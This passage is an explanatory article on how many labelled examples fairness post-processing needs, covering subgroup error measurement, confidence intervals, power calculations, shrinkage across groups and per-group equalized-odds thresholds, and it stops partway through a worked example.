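# How many labelled examples fairness post-processing needs to reduce subgroup error

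## Correcting a finished classifier with a small labelled set

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as whether a face is a man's or a woman's, or whether an applicant will repay a loan. Many classifiers are accurate overall but much less accurate for some groups of people than for others. Fairness post-processing is a family of methods for reducing this gap after training. The user collects labelled examples, which are cases with known answers, finds where the errors fall, and adjusts the classifier's outputs without changing the model. Labelled examples cost money and can be hard to get for small groups, so it matters how many a correction needs. Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability.

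The typical user of such a correction has bought the classifier from someone else. For example, a bank might license a credit model and discover that it wrongly rejects far more applicants from one group than from another. The bank can't retrain the model because the vendor keeps it and its training data private, but it has the budget to check what happened to a few hundred past borrowers.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) documented this kind of gap in three commercial products that classified a person's sex from a photograph. They tested the products in spring 2017 on portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians. IBM's classifier had an overall error rate of 12.1%, but it was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's and Face++'s products also did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% and 34.5%.

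Most classifiers first compute a score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the positive label is, and then compare it with a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.62 gets the label "will repay" and one who scores 0.41 doesn't. Subgroup error is the share of a group's members whom the classifier labels wrongly. The audit set consists of labelled examples, unseen in training, that the client uses to find and correct errors. The test set is another batch of labelled examples, used only to measure the corrected classifier. The two sets must not overlap, because a correction tuned on one set of people usually looks better on them than on new people.

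A client with black-box access can query the model for outputs, which vary in detail, but can't see or change its internals. When Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests, Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, IBM also returned a confidence score, and none of the three let customers change the threshold. A client who gets only labels can still override some of them, but can't tell whether an error was close to the threshold or far from it.

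### Changing the outputs instead of the training

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, describe the two usual ways to intervene earlier. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some examples more weight. In-processing changes the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize, by adding a fairness constraint or penalty. Arévalo and Oliva (2026) note in *CAFP* that both often require full control of the model, but a client with black-box access has no such control.

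Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, accept that more representative training data may be the eventual goal, but they object that data from minority groups is often scarce, that a complex model needs a lot of it, and that a vendor may have little incentive to retrain a model because one client complains. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied a public college in Ontario in roughly this position. The college buys software that predicts which students will fail to finish their programmes, and its staff can't inspect the model or adjust the algorithm. The researchers couldn't test corrections on the live system, so they built a replica from the college's records, treated it as a closed system, and tried six methods of correcting its outputs.

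Does the client lose much by working only on outputs? Perhaps surprisingly little, at least in principle. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, write the corrected model as

f_fair(x) = f_base(x) + T(x),

where f_base(x) is the original score for person x and T(x) is a learned correction. For generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, they prove that two procedures have the same solution: penalizing unfairness during training, and penalizing it afterwards while keeping the corrected model close to the original. For neural networks they have no such proof, but in their experiments the two approaches traded accuracy against fairness about equally well. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a near-identical trade-off on three standard datasets, using a similar added offset.

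The equivalence result compares what the two procedures minimize. It doesn't settle whether a few hundred labels are enough to do the minimizing well.

### Why a correction can need fewer labels than a model

Kim and colleagues used more than 200,000 images to train a model that tells men's faces from women's. Such a model has to learn a great deal about faces, whereas a correction starts from the finished model's score and has to learn only where that score is off, which can be much simpler. The simplest correction sets a separate threshold for each group, so it has one free parameter, or number set from the data, per group. With four groups it has four parameters, while a typical image network has millions. A procedure with more free parameters generally needs more labels before its settings reflect real patterns rather than accidents of the sample.

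Xian and colleagues used language models to predict from census-style descriptions whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained small fair classifiers on three different inputs. The first input was four predicted probabilities, one for each combination of sex and income. The second was the language model's internal representation of the description, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the smaller model. The third was the 97 original census features, without the language model. With fewer than about 1,000 labelled examples, the four-number version did best, because a classifier can learn from four numbers quickly. With more labels it stopped improving, because the four numbers leave out information that a larger sample could have used. The census features then overtook it, and the 4,096-number version eventually beat both.

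Kim and colleagues compared correcting an income-prediction model with training new models on the same labels. Their original neural network, trained on 27,145 people, had an error of 19.3%. A correction fitted to another 3,017 people reduced the error to 14.7%. When they instead used those 3,017 labels to train four new networks, one for each combination of race and sex, the error was 19.7%, slightly higher than the original network's. The new networks had to relearn from a small sample what the original already had right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge, however, that poor training of their initial models may explain part of such gains from correction.

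Post-processing depends on the original score helping to predict outcomes within the group. If a group's applicants who repay and those who default have the same distribution of scores, moving the group's threshold only swaps wrongful rejections for wrongful approvals. More labels would help measure that failure more precisely, but fixing it would require other information about the applicants.

### The smallest cell sets the limit

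The total size of an audit set is a poor guide to what it can support. What usually matters is the number of examples in the smallest cell, where a cell is the audit examples that share both a group and a true label, such as women who repaid a loan. Take 1,000 labelled people drawn at random, a group that makes up 5% of the population, and a positive label that applies to 20% of people in every group:

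| | All labels | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5% group | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 190 | 760 |

If the client wants to raise the group's true positive rate, the share of its members with a positive label whom the classifier labels positive, only ten of the thousand labelled examples are relevant. Each of those ten people changes the measured rate by ten percentage points, so one unusual applicant can make a correction look like a success or a failure, and any confidence interval around the rate will be very wide.

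A random sample of n labelled examples contains about n × g × p cases in a cell, where g is the group's share of the population and p is the share of the group with the label in question. Getting 100 positive cases in the example would take about 10,000 random labels. Deliberately collecting examples from small groups can greatly reduce that number. The 855 face images in Kim and colleagues' best-known test came from a dataset balanced by sex and skin tone, in which dark-skinned women make up 21.4%, or roughly 180 of the 855. In the less balanced face dataset they also tried, black women were 2.1%, so 1,000 random images would include about 21.

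A very large dataset can still contain a subgroup too small to correct reliably. The Ontario college had 168,550 student records, but only 154 fell under "unknown gender", a category that combines non-binary students with students whose gender nobody recorded. McConvey and colleagues' test set included 42 of these students, and the published rates imply that 18 of them had completed their programmes. One of the six corrections raised the group's true positive rate from 0.667 to 0.722, a difference of one student (from 12 of 18 to 13 of 18). Another method, which fits a separate adjustment for each group, did not change this group's figures because the group had too few cases to learn from.

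However, a small group isn't necessarily badly served. In the college study, the researchers implemented two of the corrections so that they treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller residency group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. Both corrections widened that gap. A group's size determines how much a client can learn about it, but the client can tell whether the group needs help only from the labels.

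### Lowering a group's error and equalizing error between groups

People often treat two different aims as if they were one. The first is to lower the error of the group that the classifier serves worst. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, write its strictest form as

minimize, over classifiers Ŷ, the maximum over groups a of P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a),

where Y is the true label, Ŷ the predicted one and A the person's group. In words: choose the classifier whose worst subgroup error is as small as possible. The second aim is to make some rate equal across groups. Equalized odds, for example, requires all groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, the latter being the share of people with a negative label whom the classifier wrongly labels positive.

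Suppose one group's error is 10% and another's is 30%. Lowering the second group's error to 20% reduces subgroup error but leaves a gap, while raising the first group's error to 30% closes the gap without helping anyone. Requiring equal error rates doesn't limit how high the shared rate can be. As Zietlow and colleagues point out, a classifier that guesses at random, or gives everyone the same label, satisfies equalized odds perfectly.

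*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-served group, or every group, worse off. Its example is a hypothetical screening system that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white ones. Relabelling some borderline Black patients as high risk catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, further relabelling would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap remains. A method that aims for equality will then close the gap by relabelling some white patients as low risk, which misses more cancers without helping any Black patients.

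Post-processing tends to equalize groups by raising one and lowering the other on the measure being equalized. This follows from the usual objective, which is to find the most accurate classifier that meets the equality condition, rather than from a bug in a particular piece of software. Changing the predicted labels the model was least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases.

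Zietlow and colleagues found that a range of fairness methods for image classifiers lowered accuracy for every group, including the worst-served one. Those methods mostly intervened in training, so the result applies to post-processing only by analogy. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested post-processing directly, setting group-specific thresholds for equalized odds on four prediction tasks built from US census surveys. With no limit on accuracy loss, accuracy fell by 13.3 points both for the population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives positive and negative cases equal weight, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. Among the cases in which the thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap, only 1.7% kept accuracy within a point of the original model's.

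In the college study, one correction set a threshold for each age group so that about half of the group would be labelled "likely to succeed". This brought the shares given that label in the three main age groups within two percentage points of one another. But subgroup error, calculated from the published rates, rose from about 17% to 30% for students under 25, from 13% to 37% for those aged 25 to 35, and from 15% to 39% for those over 35. The corrected system missed fewer struggling students because it flagged many more students overall, far more than the college's advisers could handle.

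Levelling down can also pass an official check. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined the system Meta built to comply with a legal settlement over how its advertisements reach different groups. The system reduced the disparities measured under the settlement, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities.

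One safeguard is to add a no-harm condition to the equality target. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses the condition that no group's error may exceed its level under the original classifier. Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to replace the equality target with minimum acceptable rates for every group, and would keep equality measures as a warning that the system may be harming some group.

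How many labels are enough also depends on the aim. All 50 labels from the 5% group in the table help the client lower that group's overall error, but only the ten positive ones help equalize true positive rates, which also requires a usable estimate of the rate for everyone else. Equalized odds requires enough examples of every combination of group and true label, so the combination with the fewest sets the limit. Under a no-harm condition, the client must also check the groups that the classifier already served well, and a group with ten relevant labels can get noticeably worse without anyone being able to tell.

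## How many labels it takes to measure a subgroup's error

Before correcting a group's error, a client has to measure it, and any measurement from a sample is an estimate. If a classifier gets 20 of a group's 100 audit examples wrong, its error for the whole group is probably near 20%, but a different 100 people would have given a somewhat different count. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For an observed error rate p̂ from n labels, it is

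SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ),

which is 4 percentage points for 20 errors in 100. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

### The margin around one group's error

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a rule that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. The textbook rule is p̂ ± 1.96 × SE. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve, and it breaks down in small samples. If a classifier makes no errors on 20 people, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 people are too few to establish that the true rate is zero.

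Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail. They simulated 80,000 small test sets for language models whose true accuracy they had chosen themselves. With 100 examples, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the same data, also fell short. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval both held up, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

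( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

The added terms pull the centre of the interval towards 50% and stop it from collapsing to a point. For no errors in 20, it runs from 0% to 16%. For an observed error of 20%, the intervals are:

| Labels in the group | Errors | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8.9 points | 8.1% to 41.6% | 33.5 points |
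| 50 | 10 | 5.7 points | 11.2% to 33.0% | 21.8 points |
| 100 | 20 | 4.0 points | 13.3% to 28.9% | 15.5 points |
| 400 | 80 | 2.0 points | 16.4% to 24.2% | 7.8 points |

So with 50 labels, a client can't distinguish a group whose error is 12% from one whose error is 32%. In the earlier example, the 5% group had only ten positive cases. If the classifier got eight of them right, the interval for the group's true positive rate would run from 49% to 94%.

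These formulas also assume independent examples, so ten photographs of one person don't count as ten people. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed a test of five commercial speech recognition systems that contained 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. Treating the snippets as independent suggested that race and sex interacted in their effect on errors. When they first averaged the results for each speaker, the intervals became much wider and they found no clear evidence of an interaction.

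### Telling two groups apart

Comparing two groups takes more labels than measuring one, since both rates are uncertain. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. The significance level is the probability that it reports a difference when there is none. Auditors commonly aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level. For two groups with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an average rate p̄, each group then needs about

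n = ( 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

labels. To tell 10% error from 20%, the average is 15% and the formula gives (1.96 × 0.505 + 0.84 × 0.5)² / 0.01, or about 199 labels per group. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 686. Even with that many, one audit in five would miss the gap.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, adapt this kind of calculation to auditors who can query a model but have to collect their own labels. Their formula allows the groups to differ in size:

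n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( σ₁²/q + σ₂²/(1 − q) ) / (τ − U)².

Here n is the total number of labels, q is the share of them drawn from group 1, τ is the gap the auditor expects, and U is the largest gap the auditor would tolerate, which can be zero. For an error rate p, σ² is p(1 − p). For a true positive rate p, σ² is p(1 − p) divided by the share of the group with a positive label, because examples with a negative label don't affect that rate. This formula is slightly simpler than the previous one and gives 197 and 683 labels per group for the two examples.

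The total is smallest when the auditor draws labels in proportion to each group's σ. For error rates of 10% and 20%, this means taking 43% of the labels from the first group and 57% from the second, for a total of 385. An equal split needs 394, so little depends on getting the proportions exactly right. A random sample does much worse. If the group with 20% error is only 5% of the population, the total rises to about 2,590, of which about 130 fall in the small group. Even an auditor who knew the large group's error exactly would need about 126 labels from the small one. If the gap were in true positive rates, and 20% of each group had a positive label, the random sample would have to include about 13,000 people. (How to divide a labelling budget between groups is the subject of a later section.)

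Singh and colleagues applied the formula to an income-prediction model whose true positive rate was 79% for white people and 68% for Black people. Detecting that 11-point gap takes 1,379 labels even with the best split. Detecting a 3-point gap in the true negative rate takes 6,540 labels, and detecting the 0.3-point gap in the share of negative predictions that are correct would take 846,671.

Detecting a gap also takes far fewer labels than measuring its size. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) simulated two groups with true positive rates of 95% and 90%. The smaller group made up 20% of the population, and a fifth of each group had a positive label. A 95% chance of estimating the 5-point gap to within one point required at least 96,000 random labels. By Singh and colleagues' formula, detecting the same gap with 80% power would take about 8,000 if the smaller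 group had the lower rate. When Ji and colleagues drew samples of 50, 100 and 200 labels from four real datasets, many estimates of the gap were two or three times too large, and in a fair number the wrong group appeared worse served.

Real audits often fall short of these numbers. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, divided its held-out patients into 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. By the calculation above, 308 patients per group are enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 20% rate, but not from a 15% rate.

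The planning formulas are also rough in small groups because they use the same bell-curve approximation as the textbook interval. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared predicted and simulated power for detecting a difference in how well two models rank patients. The predictions were noticeably off in small subgroups and became more accurate from about 200 patients.

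A test that finds no gap doesn't establish that the groups have equal error. To show that its model is fair, an organisation can reverse the test, as Singh and colleagues suggest for internal audits. The reversed test assumes that the gap exceeds the tolerated size, and the organisation can call the model fair only if the data contradict that assumption. If it has too few labels, it can't call the model fair, even if the gap is within the tolerated size.

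### Tests for groups that are still too small

Sample-size formulas help before an audit, but some groups will still be small, and the auditor has to decide what to conclude about them. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose a test that changes method when the counts are low. They developed it mainly for statistical parity, which compares a group's rate of positive predictions with everyone else's and so doesn't require true labels. The same test compares true positive rates when it is restricted to people whose true label is positive.

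The procedure counts the positive and negative predictions inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, it computes a standard confidence interval for the difference in rates. If any count is lower, it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every combination of the four proportions as equally likely and then updates on the counts. It draws many sets of proportions from the updated distribution, computes the difference in rates for each set, and takes the middle 95% of those differences as the interval. With either method, the test reports a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

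The switch matters for small subgroups. One subgroup in Ferrara and colleagues' census data had only two members in the test data. The textbook interval for its gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, while the Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points. Bootstrapping gave the same falsely precise interval as the textbook method. For a group of 1,522, the textbook and Bayesian intervals were nearly identical. Ferrara and colleagues also varied the count at which the procedure switches to the textbook method. Across all subgroups and 20 random splits of the census data, the procedure reported 1,159 violations with a cutoff of 1, 1,118 with a cutoff of 5, and 1,097 with a cutoff of 30. Raising the cutoff further, even to 1,000, barely changed the total.

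They also compared the test with the common practice of flagging any gap above 10 points. On data about criminal defendants, this fixed rule flagged one small group in roughly half of the random splits, while the size-adaptive test never flagged it. On the census data, the test detected a gap of under 10 points in a large group, which the fixed rule missed.

Some groups are too small for the test to report a disadvantage, however badly the classifier treats them. When half the population gets a negative prediction, at least nine members of a group of ten must get one before the test reports a disadvantage. When 90% of the population gets a negative prediction, the group must have at least 35 members, even if all of them get one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which builds on this test, simulated data with a 15-point gap. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs with 5 relevant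 examples in the group, and in about 95% with 120. The paper recommends calling a group "unresolved" when the test finds nothing and the sample is small. If an auditor suspects harm in such a group, the paper suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the organisation makes its decisions.

### Measuring many groups at once

Checking only a few broad groups can miss serious problems. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a population divided evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that gives a positive label only to Black men and white women. Half of each sex and half of each race get a positive label, so an audit of race and sex separately finds nothing wrong, even though no Black woman or white man gets one.

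Checking every combination also produces false alarms. An auditor who runs 20 tests at the 5% level on an even-handed classifier will get one false alarm on average. Choosing the worst-looking group also exaggerates how bad it is, which matters later for detecting overfitting. The simplest remedy for false alarms, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 comparisons, each test uses 0.25% instead of 5%, and telling 10% error from 20% takes about 380 labels per group instead of 199. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* used a less strict correction on a German credit dataset. With 500 test examples and about 31 overlapping groups, the audit confirmed an average of 0.3 violations. The groups were so small that this result is very weak evidence about whether the model was fair.

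The number of labels per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Suppose an auditor wants all K estimated error rates to be within ε of the truth at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. For one group with n labels, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a larger miss to 2exp(−2nε²), whatever the true rate. Across K groups, the chance of at least one miss is therefore no more than K times that. Setting the total equal to δ and solving for n gives

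n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²) labels in every group.

For a margin of 5 points and a 95% chance of success, this comes to about 740 labels for one group, 1,200 each for ten groups, 1,660 each for a hundred and 2,120 each for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the number of groups adds about 460 labels per group. The bound is conservative, since the usual approximation needs at most 385 labels for a single group.

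With d yes-or-no attributes there can be 2^d groups, and the logarithm turns that number back into a multiple of d. Kearns and colleagues accordingly put the number of examples needed to estimate 2^d averages at O(d/ε²), where O(·) leaves out constant multiples. They also cover infinite families of groups, such as every group that a weighted sum of attributes and a cutoff can define. The logarithm of K is then useless, so they replace it with the VC dimension, the largest number of people that the family can divide in every possible way. For weighted sums of the 18 attributes in their experiment, it is 19. With m examples in total, their bound on the estimation error, applied to a single finished classifier, is roughly

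√( (VC(G) × log m + log(1/δ)) / m ),

where G is the family of groups. It holds for every group in the family at once. Some limit on the family is essential, because otherwise one of the groups would be "everyone the classifier got wrong", and no imperfect classifier could pass.

The bound is less precise for small groups because it applies to a group's gap multiplied by its share of the population. For false positive rates, the share includes only group members with a negative label. If the bound guarantees this product to within 0.01, the gap is accurate to within 2 points for a group that makes up half the population, but only to within 20 points for a group that makes up 5%. Estimating the smaller group's gap to within 5 points requires a margin a quarter as large, which takes about 16 times as many examples. The weighting also affects which groups look worst, because even a severe gap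 in a tiny group gives a small product. Ferrara and colleagues plotted this kind of product for their own datasets and found no single cutoff that separated the groups with statistically significant gaps from the rest.

Even with enough labels, finding the worst group can take too much computation. Kearns and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions in computer science, that no efficient algorithm can always find the worst group in some simple families of groups. In their experiments, though, ordinary regression methods worked well for this search.

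### Borrowing information from other groups

So far each group's estimate has used only its own labels. An auditor can do better on average by assuming that groups served by the same classifier have somewhat similar error rates. Suppose the classifier gets 3 of a small group's 10 audit examples wrong, while its overall error is 10%. The raw estimate is 30%, with a Wilson interval from 11% to 60%. The auditor could treat the overall rate as if it were worth 40 extra labels, 4 of them errors. The combined estimate is then

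(3 + 4) / (10 + 40) = 14%.

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls a group's estimate toward the overall rate. The group's own data have a weight of 10/50, or 20%. With 400 labels and 120 errors, the weight would be 91% and the estimate about 28%, so the assumption matters less as labels accumulate.

The result depends heavily on the 40, which in Bayesian terms corresponds to assuming that true error rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. This gives the small group a 95% interval of about 6% to 25%. If the group's true error is 30%, the interval misses it, and the client may decide that the group needs no correction. Ji and colleagues avoid this in their simplest method by using a prior worth only two labels, which changes most estimates very little but leaves them very uncertain.

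Empirical Bayes methods set the amount of shrinkage from the data. If μ is the average across groups, τ² the estimated variance of the true rates between groups, and σ²/n the sampling variance of one group's observed rate, the estimate is

μ + ( τ² / (τ² + σ²/n) ) × (observed rate − μ).

When the groups differ a lot, τ² is large and each group's estimate stays close to its own observed rate. When the differences are no larger than chance would produce, the estimates move close to the average.

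Herlihy and colleagues extend the idea to intersecting groups. An audit may include few Hispanic women over 80 but many women, many Hispanic people and many people over 80. Their structured regression predicts each group's rate from its race, age and sex, from other group averages such as the number of earlier hospital visits, and from a separate term for each combination of race, age and sex. A penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero. The model reproduces the raw rates if there is no penalty and gives every group the same rate if the penalty is very large. They choose a penalty in between by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and checking it on the rest.

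They tested this on 73,988 hospital admissions of diabetes patients, treating the full set as the truth and drawing 5,000 at a time as the audit set. Of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex, eight had fewer than 10 patients in the audit set, and Hispanic women over 80 had only six. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and the James–Stein estimator, an older shrinkage formula, were all much more accurate than the raw rates. The improvement was largest in groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. Structured regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true value about as often as they should. A competing Bayesian method produced even narrower intervals, but they did not contain the true value often enough.

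A 20% narrower interval is a modest gain. By the square-root rule, it is equivalent to having about 56% more labels, or 16 instead of 10. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), another study that borrows information across groups, obtained useful estimates for Black patients in a COVID-19 dataset even though only 11 of them were false negatives. Its intervals for American Indian and Alaska Native patients were still too wide.

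Pooling is risky when the smallest group differs from the others. Shrinkage reduces the average error of the estimates across all groups, but auditors are often looking for the one group that is unlike the rest, and shrinkage moves that group's estimate the furthest. In the speech recognition data, structured regression lowered the estimated error for Black men, the worst-served group, and raised it for white women, the best-served. It moved the estimates more when the analysis counted speakers instead of snippets, because the groups were then smaller. Some of that movement probably removed chance variation, but the audit data alone can't show how much.

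The choice of what to pool also matters. In Kearns and colleagues' example, a regression with terms for race and sex but none for their combination would predict a positive rate of 50% for all four groups, though each group's true rate is either 0% or 100%. Herlihy and colleagues include the combination terms for this reason, but with few labels the penalty can still remove them. Merging small groups into an "other" category is a cruder form of pooling, and it can average a badly served group with a well-served one. An auditor who pools should therefore also report each group's raw count and unpooled interval. If the pooled and unpooled estimates lead to different decisions, the group needs more labels.

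### Adding cases without labels

A bank may know the outcomes of only a few hundred loans but have scores for thousands of applicants. If the scores were accurate, so that 80% of the people who scored 0.8 repaid their loans, the label "will repay" would be right for 80% of them, and the bank could estimate its error without knowing any outcomes. Scores are rarely that accurate, so Ji and colleagues use the labelled examples to learn how to adjust them. They fit a three-parameter curve for each group, assuming that the groups' curves are similar. They then apply the curves to the unlabelled people's scores and average the estimated chances of error.

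The gains were large when labels were very scarce. For a neural network on census data, ten labels alone gave an average error of 16.5 points in the estimated accuracy gap between racial groups, and adding unlabelled examples reduced it to 3.9. With 200 labels, the average error for the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 16.3 points to 4.3, but in a German credit dataset the corresponding error rose from 0.7 points to 1.6. The method's intervals also became overconfident as the number of labels grew, probably because a three-parameter curve can't match every pattern of errors, which more labels don't fix. The method also needs the model's scores, so a client whose vendor returns only predicted labels can't use it.

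Later methods use the same basic idea. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) estimates the missing labels separately within each group, using the score and other information about each person, and its advantage depends on how accurate those estimates are. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) tested a related method on hospital records. The method reduced the error of subgroup performance estimates by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using labelled data alone.

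Prediction-powered inference adds a safeguard against bad guesses. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

λ × (average guess on unlabelled cases) + average of (truth − λ × guess) on labelled cases,

where λ sets how much to rely on the guesses. Suppose λ is 1 and a predictor guesses that the classifier is wrong for 12% of a group's 5,000 unlabelled members. Among 100 labelled members, the predictor guesses 11% but the classifier is actually wrong for 16%. The estimate is 12% + (16% − 11%) = 17%. For any fixed λ the estimate is right on average, even if the guesses are consistently too high or too low, because the labelled cases reveal the bias and the second term removes it. That correction still has to come from the group's own labels, however. For a group with ten, it is an average of ten differences, and it will be steady only if the predictor is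 good at telling which of the group's members the classifier gets wrong.

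## Setting a separate threshold for each group

The most direct way to close a gap in error rates is to treat the groups' outputs differently. If reliable borrowers in one group tend to score lower than those in another, a lender can approve more of them by lowering that group's threshold. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro set out the standard method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It is designed to achieve equalized odds and uses only the classifier's output, the true label and the group for each person in the audit set.

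### The equalized-odds correction

Suppose a bank's vendor returns only labels, not scores. The bank first measures the true positive rate and false positive rate in each group. In this example, the true positive rate is 90% in group A and 70% in group B, and the false positive rate is 20% in both.

The bank then sets two probabilities for each group. One, p₁, is the chance that a person with a positive label keeps it. The other, p₀, is the chance that a person with a negative label gets a positive one instead. With p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 0, nothing changes. In general, the group's new rates are

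new TPR = p₁ × TPR + p₀ × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = p₁ × FPR + p₀ × (1 − FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the measured true and false positive rates. Two groups make four probabilities in all. The new rates and the overall error are all weighted sums of these probabilities. Finding the most accurate setting that equalizes both rates is therefore a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly.

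Suppose half of all applicants repay. The solution leaves decisions for group B unchanged and makes those for group A less accurate, with p₁ = 0.77 and p₀ = 0.06. The bank rejects 23% of the group A applicants whom the classifier approved and approves 6% of those it rejected, choosing both sets at random. Group A's true positive rate falls to 70% and its false positive rate stays at 20%. Nobody in group B benefits, because the labels don't show which of its rejected applicants came close to approval. If only 20% of applicants repay, the most accurate solution is to reject everyone, which gives an error of 20% instead of 22%.

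With scores, the bank can set a different threshold for each group. Moving a group's threshold raises or lowers its true and false positive rates together, and the possible pairs of rates form the group's ROC curve. The bank looks for the best pair that both groups can reach. If that pair isn't on a group's curve, the bank can still reach it by choosing at random between two thresholds for each member of the group. This takes at most three numbers per group: two thresholds and the probability of using the first. If the bank wants to equalize only true positive rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, one threshold per group is usually enough, without randomness.

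The random choices can be hard to defend. Two applicants from the same group with the same score may get different decisions, and the bank can't give either of them a reason.

### How sampling error carries over

A correction with four free numbers can fit little noise, but it is calculated as if the measured rates were exact. If a group has 40 positive cases and a true positive rate of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or 6.3 percentage points. Under the formula above, an error in the measured rate changes the new rate by (p₁ − p₀) times that error. If the correction leaves a group's predictions unchanged, p₁ − p₀ is 1 and the full error carries over.

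So even if the correction makes the gap zero in the audit set, the gap among new applicants will typically be about 6 points, and about one time in twenty it will be more than 12. This assumes that the other group is large enough for its own error not to matter. Reducing the typical gap to 2 points takes 400 positive cases. For the 5% group in the first section's example, that means 40,000 randomly sampled labelled examples instead of 4,000. Shrinkage can make the measured rates less variable, but it may also obscure the error in the group that needs correcting.

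Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, study how the required number of labels grows. They first point out that exact equality in a sample is the wrong target. If one group has two positive cases and the other has three, the first group's true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The rates match only if the classifier gets all of the positive cases right or all of them wrong. Woodworth and colleagues therefore allow a gap of up to α in either rate. To distinguish a classifier with no gap from one with a gap of at least α, with probability 1 − δ, their test needs more than

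16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × P)

labels, where P is the smallest cell's share of the population. For a 10-point gap, 95% confidence and a cell that makes up 1% of the population, this comes to about a million labels, or roughly 10,000 in the smallest cell. The usual power calculation asks for a few hundred. The bound is so high because it covers the worst case and nobody tuned its constants, so it is no use for planning an audit. Its form is more informative: halving the tolerated gap takes four times as many labels, and halving the smallest cell's share takes twice as many.

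Woodworth and colleagues' second result is the best theoretical argument for correcting with a small audit set. They propose training a classifier under a fairness constraint on half of the labels, then applying the equalized-odds correction with the other half. The number of labels the correction needs to bring the gap below α again grows as 1/(α²P), no matter how complex the classifier is, so correcting a gap takes no more labels than detecting it, up to a constant factor. Constrained training alone has no such guarantee, and they construct a case in which the gap it leaves grows with the number of classifiers it can choose from.

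If neither rate differs between groups by more than α, equalizing both exactly adds at most α to the overall error.

### A failure that more labels can't fix

That limit is not very informative when the original gap is very large. In one of Woodworth and colleagues' examples, half of the population has a positive label, group membership matches the label for nearly everyone, and one other feature matches it slightly less often. If those match rates are 95% and 90%, a classifier trained only for accuracy will use group membership and ignore the other feature, giving an error of 5%. Its true positive rate is 100% in one group and 0% in the other.

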